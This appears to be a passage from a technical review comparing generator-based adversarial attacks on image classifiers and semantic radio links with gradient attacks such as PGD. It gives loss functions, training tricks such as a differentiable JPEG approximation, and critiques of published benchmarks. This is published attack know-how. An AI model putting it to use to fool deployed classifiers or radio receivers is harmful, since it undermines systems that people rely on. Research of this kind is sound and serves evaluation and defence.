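C-GSP in effect learned to draw a faint picture of the target class over the photograph. To test this, researchers stretched its perturbations to the full brightness range and showed them to classifiers without the photographs. Three networks not used in training gave the target class an average probability of 35% to 46%, compared with less than 1% for perturbations from the momentum method.

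The tanh in step 3 keeps the output within the budget and, because it flattens gradually, leaves some gradient. Clipping an output of 2ε to ε also respects the budget, but the gradient is then zero, so that pixel contributes nothing to the generator's training. In a test with a single target class, tanh raised targeted success on five other networks by 4 to 13 percentage points over clipping.

### Staying close or looking real

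Baluja and Fischer use the L2 distance to keep the altered image close to the original, and they choose the desired answer r so that little needs to change. They take the classifier's probabilities for the clean image, raise the target's probability to 1.5 times the highest, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the earlier photograph, with 71% for "cat", 26% for "dog" and 3.5% for "ostrich", the desired answer becomes about 52% "ostrich", 35% "cat" and 13% "dog". The generator only has to move "ostrich" to the top and can leave "cat" in second place.

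This loss sets no fixed limit on how much the picture may change, so β controls the size of the change. When Baluja and Fischer lowered β from 0.010 to 0.001, one generator's average targeted success rate rose from 69% to 96%, but the digits looked less like the originals. With β at 0.010, they found no 0 that they could turn into a 1.

AdvGAN, the method of Xiao and colleagues, adds a discriminator. Its generator G outputs a perturbation, and its loss is

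L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge.

L_adv is low when the classifier assigns x + G(x) the target label. L_GAN is low when the discriminator cannot distinguish x + G(x) from a clean image. L_hinge is max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which is zero until the perturbation's L2 norm exceeds a chosen limit c. The discriminator trains alongside the generator, as in any GAN.

On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 0.3, the attack's success rate was 98.3% with the full loss, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% with a loss like Baluja and Fischer's. It is surprising that the discriminator helped, because its purpose is to make images realistic, and adding a second objective should make it harder to fool the classifier. The discriminator may have made training more stable or helped the generator cope with new images, but these three figures aren't enough to tell.

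### Most generators need a clean image

Most generator-based attacks, including C-GSP and AdvGAN, need a clean input, although they are often described as working without one. Baluja and Fischer built two versions of their network, one that outputs a perturbation and one that redraws the whole image as an autoencoder would. Both start from the clean image. *AdvGAN++* (2019) feeds its generator latent features instead of the image.

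*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) also computes a perturbation for each image, but changes the training goal. A loss built on one classifier's labels depends on the boundaries between its classes, which differ from network to network. The paper's method, TTP, instead trains the generator to make the perturbed images, as a group, resemble real images of the target class. WideResNet assigned the chosen label to 32.6% of the photographs perturbed by a generator trained on a different network, VGG-19.

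Some recent generators also need a second image. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) introduced CD-MTA, in which the attacker supplies a clean image and any picture of the target class. The loss compares the adversarial image with the target picture in a middle layer of a classifier, where the features represent shapes and textures but not yet a predicted class. A second term measures how well the generator's own encoder recovers the target picture's features from the adversarial image. Gonçalves and colleagues describe the result as a double reconstruction, in which people see the clean image while the network detects the target.

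CD-MTA never uses class names, so it can target classes it wasn't trained on. Gonçalves and colleagues trained it on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it succeeded 63% of the time on ResNet-50 and 57% on ResNet-152, but only 9% on a transformer. C-GSP succeeded less than 0.2% of the time on all three models because it has no useful list of numbers to represent an unfamiliar class.

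The results on entirely different datasets are harder to interpret. On photographs of 200 bird species, CD-MTA reached 6% to 13%, far above the 0.5% expected by chance. On datasets with ten classes, chance would give about 10%. CD-MTA scored 16% to 19% on house numbers, 9% to 13% on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and under 7% on those in STL-10, so of these three, it showed much control over the label only on house numbers.

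*AIM* (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025) uses a guiding picture in a similar way, to scale and shift the features inside the generator. Its loss pulls the adversarial image towards the guiding picture and pushes it away from the clean one, in both the logits and a middle layer.

Some generators even take several steps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, run theirs repeatedly:

xₜ = clip(xₜ₋₁ + G(xₜ₋₁, x₀)).

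One generator-based attack resembles PGD but uses a trained network in place of the gradient. Each step also uses the clean image x₀ because the perturbation kept growing without it. The research focuses on untargeted attacks.

### One perturbation for unknown inputs

An attacker who cannot see the input can train a generator to turn random noise into a perturbation. During training, the attacker adds each perturbation to many sample inputs and lowers the average loss, as with a universal perturbation. After training, the attacker adds a generated perturbation to each new input.

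An attacker who needs only one perturbation can optimise it directly, without a network. A generator is useful when the attacker needs many different perturbations. In the radio attack that Le and colleagues studied, the perturbations had to pass for ordinary channel noise, and a single repeated pattern would presumably be easy to spot and subtract.

### Building the whole image from noise

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, drop the clean image altogether. They first train a conditional GAN, whose generator G takes random noise z and a label y and draws a picture of that class. Then they search for noise that makes G draw a picture the attacked classifier f gets wrong. As Wang and colleagues restate it, the search starts from random noise z⁰ and minimises

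λ₁ · mean(max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)) − λ₂ · log C(y | G(z, y)) − max{log f(k | G(z, y)) : k ≠ y}.

The first term keeps the noise near its starting point. The second rewards images that another classifier, C, still labels as y. The last rewards any wrong prediction from f, and an attacker could make the attack targeted by fixing k.

*Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) summarises the definition behind this work, in which an unrestricted adversarial example is any image x for which f(x) ≠ o(x), where o is again the oracle that gives the correct label. The definition sets no limit on distance.

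Song and colleagues train their generator once, but they run a separate search for every adversarial image. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, this search took at least two and a half minutes for 1,000 digits. AT-GAN moves the search into training, which has two stages.

In the first stage, Wang and colleagues train an ordinary conditional GAN on labelled images. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator rates its images as realistic and when a classifier classifies them as the requested class. The trained generator, G_o, produces a normal image of a 3 from noise and the label "3".

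In the second stage, they make a copy, G_a, and keep training it while G_o stays fixed. The loss is

α · H(f(G_a(z, y)), y_t) + β · ‖G_o(z, y) + ρ − G_a(z, y)‖₂,

where H is cross-entropy, y_t is the target label and ρ is a small amount of random noise. At the start, both generators turn the same noise into the same 3, and f answers "3". If the target is "8", the first term changes G_a until f answers "8", while the second holds its picture near the one from G_o. After training, the attacker needs only G_a, some noise and a label.

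The picture from G_o serves as the clean image during this stage. The attacker doesn't have to supply it, but G_o must first be trained on real images with labels that identify which ones are 3s. C-GSP and Baluja and Fischer's networks can train on unlabelled images, so a method that needs no clean input during the attack may have stricter requirements for its training data.

Wang and colleagues argue that AT-GAN's pictures follow almost the same distribution as real ones. They offer a proof that the distributions of G_a and G_o converge as the distance between their pictures shrinks to zero. But they wrongly assume that a small distance between pictures implies a small difference between probability densities. For example, brightening every picture by 0.001 leaves each one close to its original, yet the two sets may have no picture in common.

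AT-GAN's results also count against the claim that its digits and real ones have nearly identical distributions. One of the tested classifiers misclassified 0.9% of real MNIST digits and 98.7% of AT-GAN's. If AT-GAN's digits match their intended labels, nearly identical distributions could not produce such different error rates. The generated digits may still look like real ones to a person, which is what matters to an attacker.

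### Diffusion models

*Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to give the generator information about what the target looks like. The paper argues that a class name or a plain list of numbers carries no spatial detail. Perturbations from C-GSP lacked the pointer and scale markings when the target was "barometer", and gathered at the edges of the image when it was "fig".

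This method passes the target label through parts of Stable Diffusion, which turn it into a small two-dimensional grid of features. The generator combines this grid with features of the clean image and outputs a perturbation within an L∞ budget. Stable Diffusion only represents the target, so the attacker still has to supply a clean image. During training, random masks hide parts of the perturbation, so the remaining parts have to contain enough of the target on their own. The everywhere attack uses gradients for the same purpose.

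Other attacks use a diffusion model to generate the adversarial image. Liu, Peng and colleagues describe DiffAttack, which optimises a perturbation in the latent space of a trained diffusion model, and AdvDiff, which steers the denoising steps towards an adversarial image. AdvDiff's images are unrestricted, so a realistic appearance does not establish what the correct label is.

### Who decides what the picture shows?

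A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so an adversarial image made within a small perturbation budget keeps the true label of the clean image. An image generated from noise has no clean original to take a label from.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies when using it | Source of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Baluja and Fischer's networks, AdvGAN, TTP | Clean image | Clean image |
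| C-GSP | Clean image and target class | Clean image |
| CD-MTA, AIM | Clean image and a picture of the target class | Clean image |
| Noise-to-perturbation generators | Noise | Whatever input receives the perturbation |
| Song and colleagues' search | Noise and a class, then a new search | The requested class, if the picture shows it |
| AT-GAN | Noise and a class | The requested class, if the picture shows it |

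This problem is worst for targeted attacks, because the simplest way to make a classifier output "8" is to generate an image of an 8. AT-GAN discourages this only through a distance penalty, which is not a hard limit. Wang and colleagues note that the adversarial digits in their targeted examples don't keep the shape of the digits G_o generated.

Suppose AT-GAN generates 100 images for the label "3", and the classifier labels 95 of them "8". People who look at those 95 see a 3 in 55, an 8 in 30, and no digit in 10. An automatic count would give a targeted success rate of 95%, but the actual rate is 55%, because the classifier misread only the 55 images that look like 3s.

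A second classifier is not a reliable check on the first, because adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. When Wang and colleagues used AT-GAN to attack one MNIST classifier, the same pictures fooled another 65% of the time. If both classifiers label a picture "8", it may be an 8, or it may be a 3 that fools both.

Song and colleagues report that people judged their images to be legitimate and to belong to the intended class. Wang and colleagues agree that Song's method needs human evaluation, because an image can be unrealistic even if classifier C assigns it the intended class. In their comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Wang and colleagues set λ₂ to zero, which turns off classifier C and removes one of the safeguards in Song's method.

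The same reasoning applies to AT-GAN, but Wang and colleagues report no human study of its images. They show sample images, marking the unrealistic ones from either method, and a two-dimensional plot in which AT-GAN's digits form separate clusters by requested class, as real digits do. The clusters suggest that images with the same requested label resemble one another, but they don't show what label a person would give them.

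### When there are few clean inputs

Starting from noise is most attractive when real examples are scarce. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that identifies people by how they walk. Its data comes from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and covers only nine people because such recordings are slow and expensive to make. Each sample gives the positions of 13 joints in three video frames, or 117 numbers.

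Zalameda and colleagues wanted to make the network more resistant to attacks by training it on adversarial examples. FGSM and PGD can only produce variations on existing recordings, and the researchers had few of these, so they trained an AT-GAN, which can generate any number of new skeletons. They then retrained the network with these skeletons and attacked it with methods it had not been trained on. The attack success rate fell by 7 percentage points for FGSM and 8 for PGD. All these attacks were untargeted.

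Training on adversarial skeletons raised accuracy on real recordings from 66.5% to 71.5%, but training on ordinary synthetic skeletons raised it to 72.2%. Using both raised it to 72.7%, and that further 0.5-point gain is well within the variation between test runs. Most of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from having more data of any kind. The adversarial skeletons do seem to add some resistance to attacks, because adding them to the ordinary synthetic ones lowered the success rate of FGSM and PGD by 5 to 6 points.

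A generator also can't produce what is missing from the recordings. The generator learned from the same nine people, and its skeletons scored 4.1 on a quality scale from 1 to 9. Real skeletons scored 8.4, and the generator's skeletons scored 4.3 before the attack training.

That scale doesn't solve the label problem because it comes from the inception score, which is high when a classifier labels samples confidently and the samples cover all the classes, even if the labels are wrong. A skeleton meant to be one person could score well because the classifier confidently labels it as another. People can check a handwritten digit at a glance, but few could tell from three frames of 13 joints which of nine strangers is walking.

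## What do comparisons of generators with gradient baselines show?

Researchers who introduce a generator-based attack usually run FGSM or PGD as a baseline. Their comparisons show that a trained generator is much faster on each new image. They are weak evidence that a generator is better at producing a chosen output, because most of the researchers either count any error as a success or put the gradient attack at a disadvantage. When researchers tuned the gradient attacks carefully, the two approaches performed about equally well.

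### A classifier that trains with its attacker

Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, wanted an attack that needs no perturbation budget. Their generator G is an autoencoder that reconstructs a clean image x. Training alters the autoencoder's internal features until the reconstruction gets a different label. Instead of the usual GAN discriminator, they train a classifier D that has one output per class and is also the network under attack.

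For a target class t, training adjusts D's weights to minimise

½ · H(D(x), y) + ½ · H(D(G(x)), t),

and G's weights to minimise

0.1 · H(D(G(x)), t) + 0.9 · L₁(x, G(x)),

where H is cross-entropy, y is the true label and L₁ measures how much the pixels have changed. The term H(D(G(x)), t) appears in both formulas, so D learns to give generated images the very label that the attacker wants. In a normal attack, the classifier's weights are fixed and nothing in its training helps the attacker.

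Suppose G adds a faint grey dot to one corner of every digit. D can then learn to output "8" whenever the dot is present and to classify the digit correctly otherwise. The attack would succeed every time, but an independently trained classifier would probably ignore the dot. This is closer to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a network during training, than to an adversarial example. Shukla and Banerjee don't test their images on an independent classifier, which would show how much of the success depends on D having learned to respond to G's changes.

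The table gives their average success rates. The baseline is a different autoencoder attack, not FGSM or PGD.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| GAN, targeted | 92.86% | 85.74% |
| Autoencoder baseline, targeted | 32.06% | 15.64% |
| GAN, untargeted | 90.83% | 87.51% |
| Autoencoder baseline, untargeted | 49.40% | 91.60% |

On MNIST, the GAN's targeted rate is higher than its untargeted rate. This is possible only because the two rates come from separate training runs, not from the same set of altered images. In the untargeted runs, the classifier D had to learn to label a generated image of digit y as 9 − y, so it had to recognise the digit first. In a targeted run, D only had to recognise that the generator G made the image. The usual reason why a target label is harder to produce doesn't apply here, because D learns to give that label.

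The joint training also made D a poor classifier. In the targeted runs, it correctly labelled an average of 88.8% of clean MNIST digits and 71.7% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 98.9% and 93.7% for the baseline's classifier. With 6 as the target, D labelled only 54% of clean digits correctly, and that run also had the highest attack success rate, 98.4%.

Shukla and Banerjee plot D's features for nine images of a 4, before and after G altered them towards a 9. The two sets form separate clusters, and they take this as a sign that the attack works in the latent space. But D is trained to separate clean images from generated ones, so the clusters would appear whether or not the altered images could fool any other model.

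### A weak baseline and a wrong average

For their baseline, Shukla and Banerjee compress an image into 8 numbers for MNIST or 32 for CIFAR-10. They then reduce these to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. They move this two-number point step by step towards the centre of the target class, convert it back to 8 or 32 numbers, decode those into a picture and check the label.

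Most of the information about the original image is lost in the plane. On CIFAR-10, 30 of the 32 directions return to their average values, and the decoded pictures had an SSIM of about 0.01 with the originals. The baseline's targeted rate was 97.5% for one class, 38.9% for another, 19.7% for a third and almost zero for the other seven. A classifier that gave every ruined picture the same label would average 10%, so the baseline's average of 15.64% shows little control. The loss of information also explains the high untargeted rate of 91.6%, as Shukla and Banerjee acknowledge.

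The baseline's printed MNIST average of 32.06% is wrong. Nine of its ten success rates add up to 361.79, so the average would be at least 36.18% even if the tenth were zero. The tenth row, for the target digit 9, lists a success rate of 32.06% and an accuracy of 9.54%. In the other nine rows these two numbers add up to 100%, so the correct success rate for 9 is probably 90.46%, which gives an average of about 45%. The GAN's ten rates average 93.76%, slightly more than the printed 92.86%. With both corrections, the GAN's lead over the baseline on MNIST falls from 61 percentage points to about 49.

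Even a corrected lead is weak evidence about gradient attacks, because the baseline never computes a gradient. Kos and colleagues' latent attack, which uses gradients, would have been a natural alternative.

### FGSM and PGD in the same study

Shukla and Banerjee compare the GAN with FGSM and PGD only by accuracy after the attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The GAN has no ε, and its result is the same in both rows for each dataset.

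| Dataset and budget | FGSM | PGD | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 75.9% | 69.4% | 9.1% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 17.6% | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | 56.5% | 5.7% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | 50.8% | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The GAN's targeted results match its untargeted ones. The study did not test targeted FGSM or PGD, so it gives no evidence that the GAN is better than either at producing a chosen label. In untargeted attacks, PGD beat the GAN at both budgets on CIFAR-10 and at the larger budget on MNIST.

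The ranking on MNIST depends on ε, so the size of the GAN's changes matters. Shukla and Banerjee give an average "L2 norm" of 0.079 for MNIST and 0.016 for CIFAR-10. These are probably root-mean-square changes per pixel, since their reported PSNR of 21.7 dB for untargeted MNIST attacks corresponds to 0.082 if pixels run from 0 to 1. An attack with a budget of ε has a root-mean-square change of at most ε, so on CIFAR-10, PGD with ε = 0.01 did more damage than the GAN while changing the images less. On MNIST, the GAN's changes are closer in size to ε = 0.1, where the GAN did far more damage than PGD. However, the GAN has no limit on how much it can change any single pixel, and the classifier was trained to help it.

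Shukla and Banerjee cite a review article for FGSM and PGD but don't specify which classifier they attacked with these methods or how many steps they used for PGD. If that classifier was trained normally, the table compares attacks on two different networks.

They also compare their results with those of ATGAN, a different method from Wang and colleagues' AT-GAN. ATGAN trains without access to any classifier, and its best success rates were 81.78% on MNIST and 87.99% on CIFAR-10. Their own GAN did about as well on CIFAR-10 even though it trains the classifier it attacks, so this comparison is hardly evidence in its favour.

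### Forcing a chosen picture

Work on protecting photographs is a much closer match in both its goals and the network it attacks. *TAFIM* (Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner, 2021) alters a portrait so that a face-editing network outputs a plain coloured image instead of an edited face. Although its purpose is defensive, this is a strict targeted attack on a reconstruction, because the whole output has to match an image chosen in advance.

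The attacks used a different target colour for each of three public networks with fixed weights, so the output also reveals which tool someone used. The target was white for pSp, which encodes and rebuilds faces; blue for SimSwap, which swaps faces; and red for StyleClip, which edits faces to match a text description.

Their generator is a UNet. It receives the photograph together with a shared pattern that training fits to all the photographs at once, and it outputs a perturbation δ for that photograph. If f is the face-editing network and t the coloured picture, the loss for one photograph is

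‖f(x + δ) − t‖₂ + λ‖δ‖₂,

plus the same two terms for the shared pattern on its own. The baselines are iterative FGSM and PGD, which take 100 steps on each photograph to minimise ‖f(x + δ) − t‖₂.

Aneja and colleagues plotted how close pSp's output came to white against how much the photograph changed. At every size of change, the generator brought the output closer to white than the gradient attacks did. It also took 10.66 milliseconds per photograph on a graphics card, while the gradient attacks took about 17.5 seconds, roughly 1,600 times as long.

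Training the generator took 100,000 steps. In that many steps, a gradient attack with 100 steps per photograph could process 1,000 photographs, or about 2,000 because each training step runs the face-editing network twice. On this rough estimate, the generator saves time after a few thousand photographs, so it makes sense for phone software but not for someone protecting a single album.

The generator's better quality is more surprising than its speed. The best perturbation for a photograph is at least as good as the generator's at the same size, so the gradient attacks, which had full access to f, must have stopped at poor solutions. Aneja and colleagues found that PGD left some outputs far from white, while the generator's results varied much less.

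The design of the baselines may explain part of this. Both start at the clean photograph rather than a random point near it, and both step along the sign of the gradient, so they are almost the same attack. Sign steps suit an L∞ budget but are inefficient when the comparison measures the change over the whole image, as the three-pixel example showed. The generator's loss penalises the L2 size directly. When Aneja and colleagues trained it with an L∞ loss instead, it did significantly worse, so some of its lead may come from the norm rather than the network.

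However, the generator also beat APGD, which adjusts its own step size, and ODI-PGD, which uses more varied starting points, so a better search was not enough to close the gap. The obvious next test would be a gradient attack that minimises the generator's full loss, including the L2 penalty.

The target also suits a generator because every photograph has to produce the same white picture, so the shared pattern can produce much of the effect. To target a different picture each time, a gradient attack only needs a new t, whereas this generator would need retraining or an extra input.

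### Surviving compression

Websites often compress photographs as JPEG files, which can destroy a perturbation. JPEG rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so no useful signal gets back to the pixels. Aneja and colleagues replace rounding during training with

x − sin(2πx)/(2π),

which stays close to a staircase but has a slope of 1 − cos(2πx). The slope is zero at whole numbers and 2 halfway between them. They pick a new compression quality at random in each training step, and test the results with real JPEG compression.

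The generator trained this way withstood compression much better than the gradient attacks. But PGD could also use the same approximation and average its gradients over several compression qualities, which the baselines didn't do. A generator trained without the approximation got much worse under compression, which shows that simulating the compression matters a lot, whichever attack one uses.

### Attacks on a radio signal

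Generators may have another advantage in semantic communication, because an attacker on the radio channel may not know what the transmitter will send. *Boosting Physical Layer Black-Box Attacks with Semantic Adversaries in Semantic Communications* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attacks a system that sends CIFAR-10 photographs over a fading channel, rebuilds them and passes them to a classifier. Its method, SemBLK, first trains a substitute for the encoder with a limited number of queries. It then trains a generator to perturb the signal so that the classifier makes mistakes, while a discriminator keeps the perturbed signal close to a real one.

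The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the rebuilt photographs. Without an attack it was 82%.

| Attack | On the source image | On the transmitted signal |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14% | 66% |
| PGD | 6% | 75% |
| Baluja and Fischer's network | 28% | 72% |
| SemBLK | 9% | 49% |

PGD was the strongest attack on the image and the weakest on the signal. The two generators also performed very differently from each other, so the results don't support a general ranking of generators and gradient attacks. All the numbers measure accuracy, so every attack in the table is untargeted.

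SemBLK's lead on the signal doesn't seem to come from damaging the picture more. The rebuilt photographs had a PSNR of 22.9 dB under SemBLK and 21.1 dB under FGSM, so FGSM damaged the picture more even though it affected the label less. However, the published tables don't list the power of the perturbations, so nobody can tell whether the attacks had equal budgets.

PGD's result on the signal is also suspicious because, with the right gradients and the same budget, an iterative attack should do at least about as well as a single step. PGD may have optimized against one random state of the channel, which had changed by the time of the test. If so, averaging the gradients over many simulated channels would probably help. PGD may also have overfitted to the substitute encoder, as Dong and colleagues describe for transfer attacks, but it isn't clear whether FGSM and PGD used the substitute or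 the real system.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications*, trained a generator, SemAdv, that turns a random number into a perturbation without taking the signal as input, so an attacker can prepare perturbations in advance. Training took about three hours. They compared SemAdv with PGD, random jamming and PGM, an older method that generates universal perturbations, with all four at the same power relative to the signal.

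In most of the tests, SemAdv was designed to make the receiver misclassify one kind of image, such as birds, without affecting the rest, while the baselines, PGD and PGM, attacked every class. SemAdv lowered accuracy on the selected class by 17 percentage points on MNIST, 18 on CIFAR-10 and 60 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, and lowered it by less than 10 points on other classes. The baselines also did more visible damage. On MNIST, PSNR fell by about 50% under PGM and 25% under PGD, but only slightly under SemAdv.

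Nan and colleagues conclude that SemAdv is less perceptible than PGD. A fairer baseline would give PGD the same objective, which raises the loss for birds, keeps it low for everything else, and averages over sample transmissions. The perturbation they allowed was also fairly strong: at −4 dB, it has 40% of the signal's power, four times the power of the channel noise in the same test.

SemAdv also underwent a truly targeted test, which is rare in this field. When retrained to make the receiver assign one chosen class to every image, it reached a 100% success rate on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 at perturbation powers between 10% and 63% of the signal's. A perturbation that does not depend on the input can thus fully control a reconstruction's label, at least for that class.

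On CIFAR-10, though, the target class was unusually easy to hit. Nan and colleagues chose the sixth class, and they mention elsewhere that the receiver tended to label every CIFAR-10 image as that class under PGM, which had no target. This resembles the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with universal perturbations. Targeting the other nine classes might give lower rates. Nan and colleagues also report no targeted rate for PGD, so their result can't show that the generator is better.

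### Generators against stronger gradient attacks

The most careful comparison is in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (December 2024), a paper on improving gradient attacks. The researchers computed targeted examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on three other ImageNet classifiers. The gradient attacks took 160 ordinary steps and then 10 steps of averaged fine-tuning. The generators were C-GSP and TTP, and TTP needs a separate network for every target class.

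Each cell gives the targeted success rate, averaged over ten target classes, for a budget of 8 and then 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The "suppression" attack also lowers the classifier's confidence in all high-confidence labels.

| Attacked classifier | Logit loss, fine-tuned | Suppression, fine-tuned | TTP | C-GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 2.7% / 23.2% | 3.7% / 24.4% | 5.7% / 39.8% | 0.4% / 30.1% |
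| DenseNet-121 | 44.8% / 78.8% | 48.3% / 80.5% | 38.6% / 79.5% | 8.3% / 67.5% |
| VGG-16 | 44.4% / 75.2% | 47.1% / 77.7% | 44.2% / 75.4% | 10.2% / 57.0% |
| Average | 30.6% / 59.1% | 33.0% / 60.9% | 29.5% / 64.9% | 6.3% / 51.5% |

With the larger budget, TTP has the best average, but only because it does better on Inception v3; it is level with the logit attack on the other two classifiers. With the smaller budget, the logit attack beats TTP on DenseNet-121 by 44.8% to 38.6%, and their averages are nearly equal. The best attack can therefore depend on the budget and on which classifiers are attacked.

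The researchers explain the reversal by saying that a generator draws patterns resembling the target class, and a small budget leaves little room for them. This fits C-GSP, whose average fell to an eighth. It fits TTP less well, since on Inception v3 the logit attack lost a larger share of its success than TTP did. TTP may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers downloaded its ten networks already trained. If they used the same networks for both budgets, at least one budget differed from the one used in training.

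The same study shows how much a generator's apparent lead depends on the gradient attack it is compared with. With random targets and a budget of 16, the gradient attack's success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 44.9% with cross-entropy, 70.0% with the logit loss and 78.6% with the logit loss and fine-tuning. TTP's rate for this pair was 79.5%. The targets differ, so the comparison is approximate, but TTP's lead would be about 35 points over cross-entropy, 10 points over the logit loss and 1 point over the logit loss with fine-tuning.

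### Comparisons since 2025

Some newer papers on generators still use gradient baselines that barely work. Liu, Peng and colleagues, whose generator represents the target label with parts of Stable Diffusion, tested the momentum method on six classifiers trained to be more robust. Its targeted success rate, averaged over eight target classes, was between 0.10% and 0.44%, and picking one of a thousand classes at random would give 0.1%. Any attack with some control over the label would beat such a baseline, so their comparison with CGNC, a competing generator that represents the target by a text description, is more informative. Their generator beat CGNC by 16.11% when the surrogate was Inception v3 and by 5.89% when it was ResNet-152.

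Gonçalves and colleagues compared CD-MTA, a generator guided by an image of the target class, only with other generators and not with gradient attacks because, they argued, other methods can't target a class missing from their training data. This is true of most generators. But the surrogate in their ImageNet tests was trained on all 1,000 classes, including the 800 left out of CD-MTA's training, so an ordinary gradient attack could have targeted any of them without further training.

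A plain logit attack would probably have beaten CD-MTA. When transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, CD-MTA hit unseen targets 34.6% of the time. The plain logit attack in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reached 70.0% with the same architectures and nominal budget, although on different images.

CD-MTA is mainly meant for victim models trained on other datasets, such as photographs of bird species. An ImageNet classifier has no logit for most of these species, so an attacker can't use the logit attack. The attacker could still run a gradient baseline by changing the pixels directly to minimise CD-MTA's feature loss. Comparing CD-MTA with this baseline would show how much the generator itself contributes.

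### What a fair comparison must match

A comparison between a generator and a gradient baseline should give both attacks the same goal. If one is targeted, the other should be too, with the same images and target labels. The untargeted success rate is a useful addition but can't replace the targeted one. The two rates are also hard to compare when the perturbation budgets differ. For instance, Li, Ma and Jiang test their generator AIM with a budget of 16/255 for targeted attacks and 10/255 for untargeted ones.

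The victim should be one network with fixed weights, trained without influence from either attack and accurate on clean images. Shukla and Banerjee report a targeted success rate of 98.94% on photographs of dog breeds, but their classifier labelled only 20.29% of the clean photographs correctly. They suspect that the low accuracy explains the high success rate.

Comparisons should test more than one budget, because the ranking of generators and gradient baselines can reverse between 8 and 16. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, runs seven gradient attacks at five L∞ budgets from 2/255 (nearly invisible) to 32/255 (plainly visible). A comparison with generators could also test several budgets, retraining the generator for each. If the generator limits the L2 size of the perturbation and the baseline limits the largest change to a pixel, each attack should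 also run under the other's limit.

The gradient attack should use a loss that suits the goal and run until more steps stop helping. The choice of variant matters too. Wang, Ge and colleagues review a family of iterative attacks, including some that look ahead before each step or average gradients from nearby points. The gradient attack should also simulate any conditions that the generator's training simulates, such as compression or a changing channel.

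When both attacks have full access to the victim, one can check whether PGD searched well enough by starting it from the generator's output and keeping the best image found along the way. The result can't be worse than the generator's. If it is much better than PGD's result from the clean image, the original baseline had stopped at a poor solution.

A fair comparison has to account for an attack's access to the victim's training data and classes, as well as to its weights. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that several generators said to attack an unknown dataset learn from a surrogate trained on that same dataset. GAKer, one of their competitors, also passes the picture of an "unseen" class through a classifier already trained on that class. The generator and the gradient attack also need matching surrogates. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* replaced ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist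 small perturbations, which raised the fine-tuned logit attack's success on Inception v3 from 18.7% to 34.2%, a gain about as large as TTP's lead on the same classifier.

The computation an attack needs includes training, which for generators like TTP grows with the number of targets. Zeng and colleagues calculate that testing TTP on random targets from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with four surrogates, would take 4,000 generators. Most comparisons therefore use ten targets or fewer, which obscures one of the main advantages of gradient attacks, that they don't need a generator trained for each target. Reporting only the time per image obscures it too. It would also be a mistake to ignore that an attacker with one target and a million images would gain a great deal from a generator.

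Finally, people have to check what the altered images show, especially when an attack has no fixed budget. In Shukla and Banerjee's targeted attacks on MNIST, the PSNR between clean and altered digits was 17.1 dB, a root-mean-square change of about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They illustrate the method by turning 4s into 9s, which they chose because the two are hard to tell apart. A few extra pixels can close the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9, and a classifier that then labels it 9 is correct.
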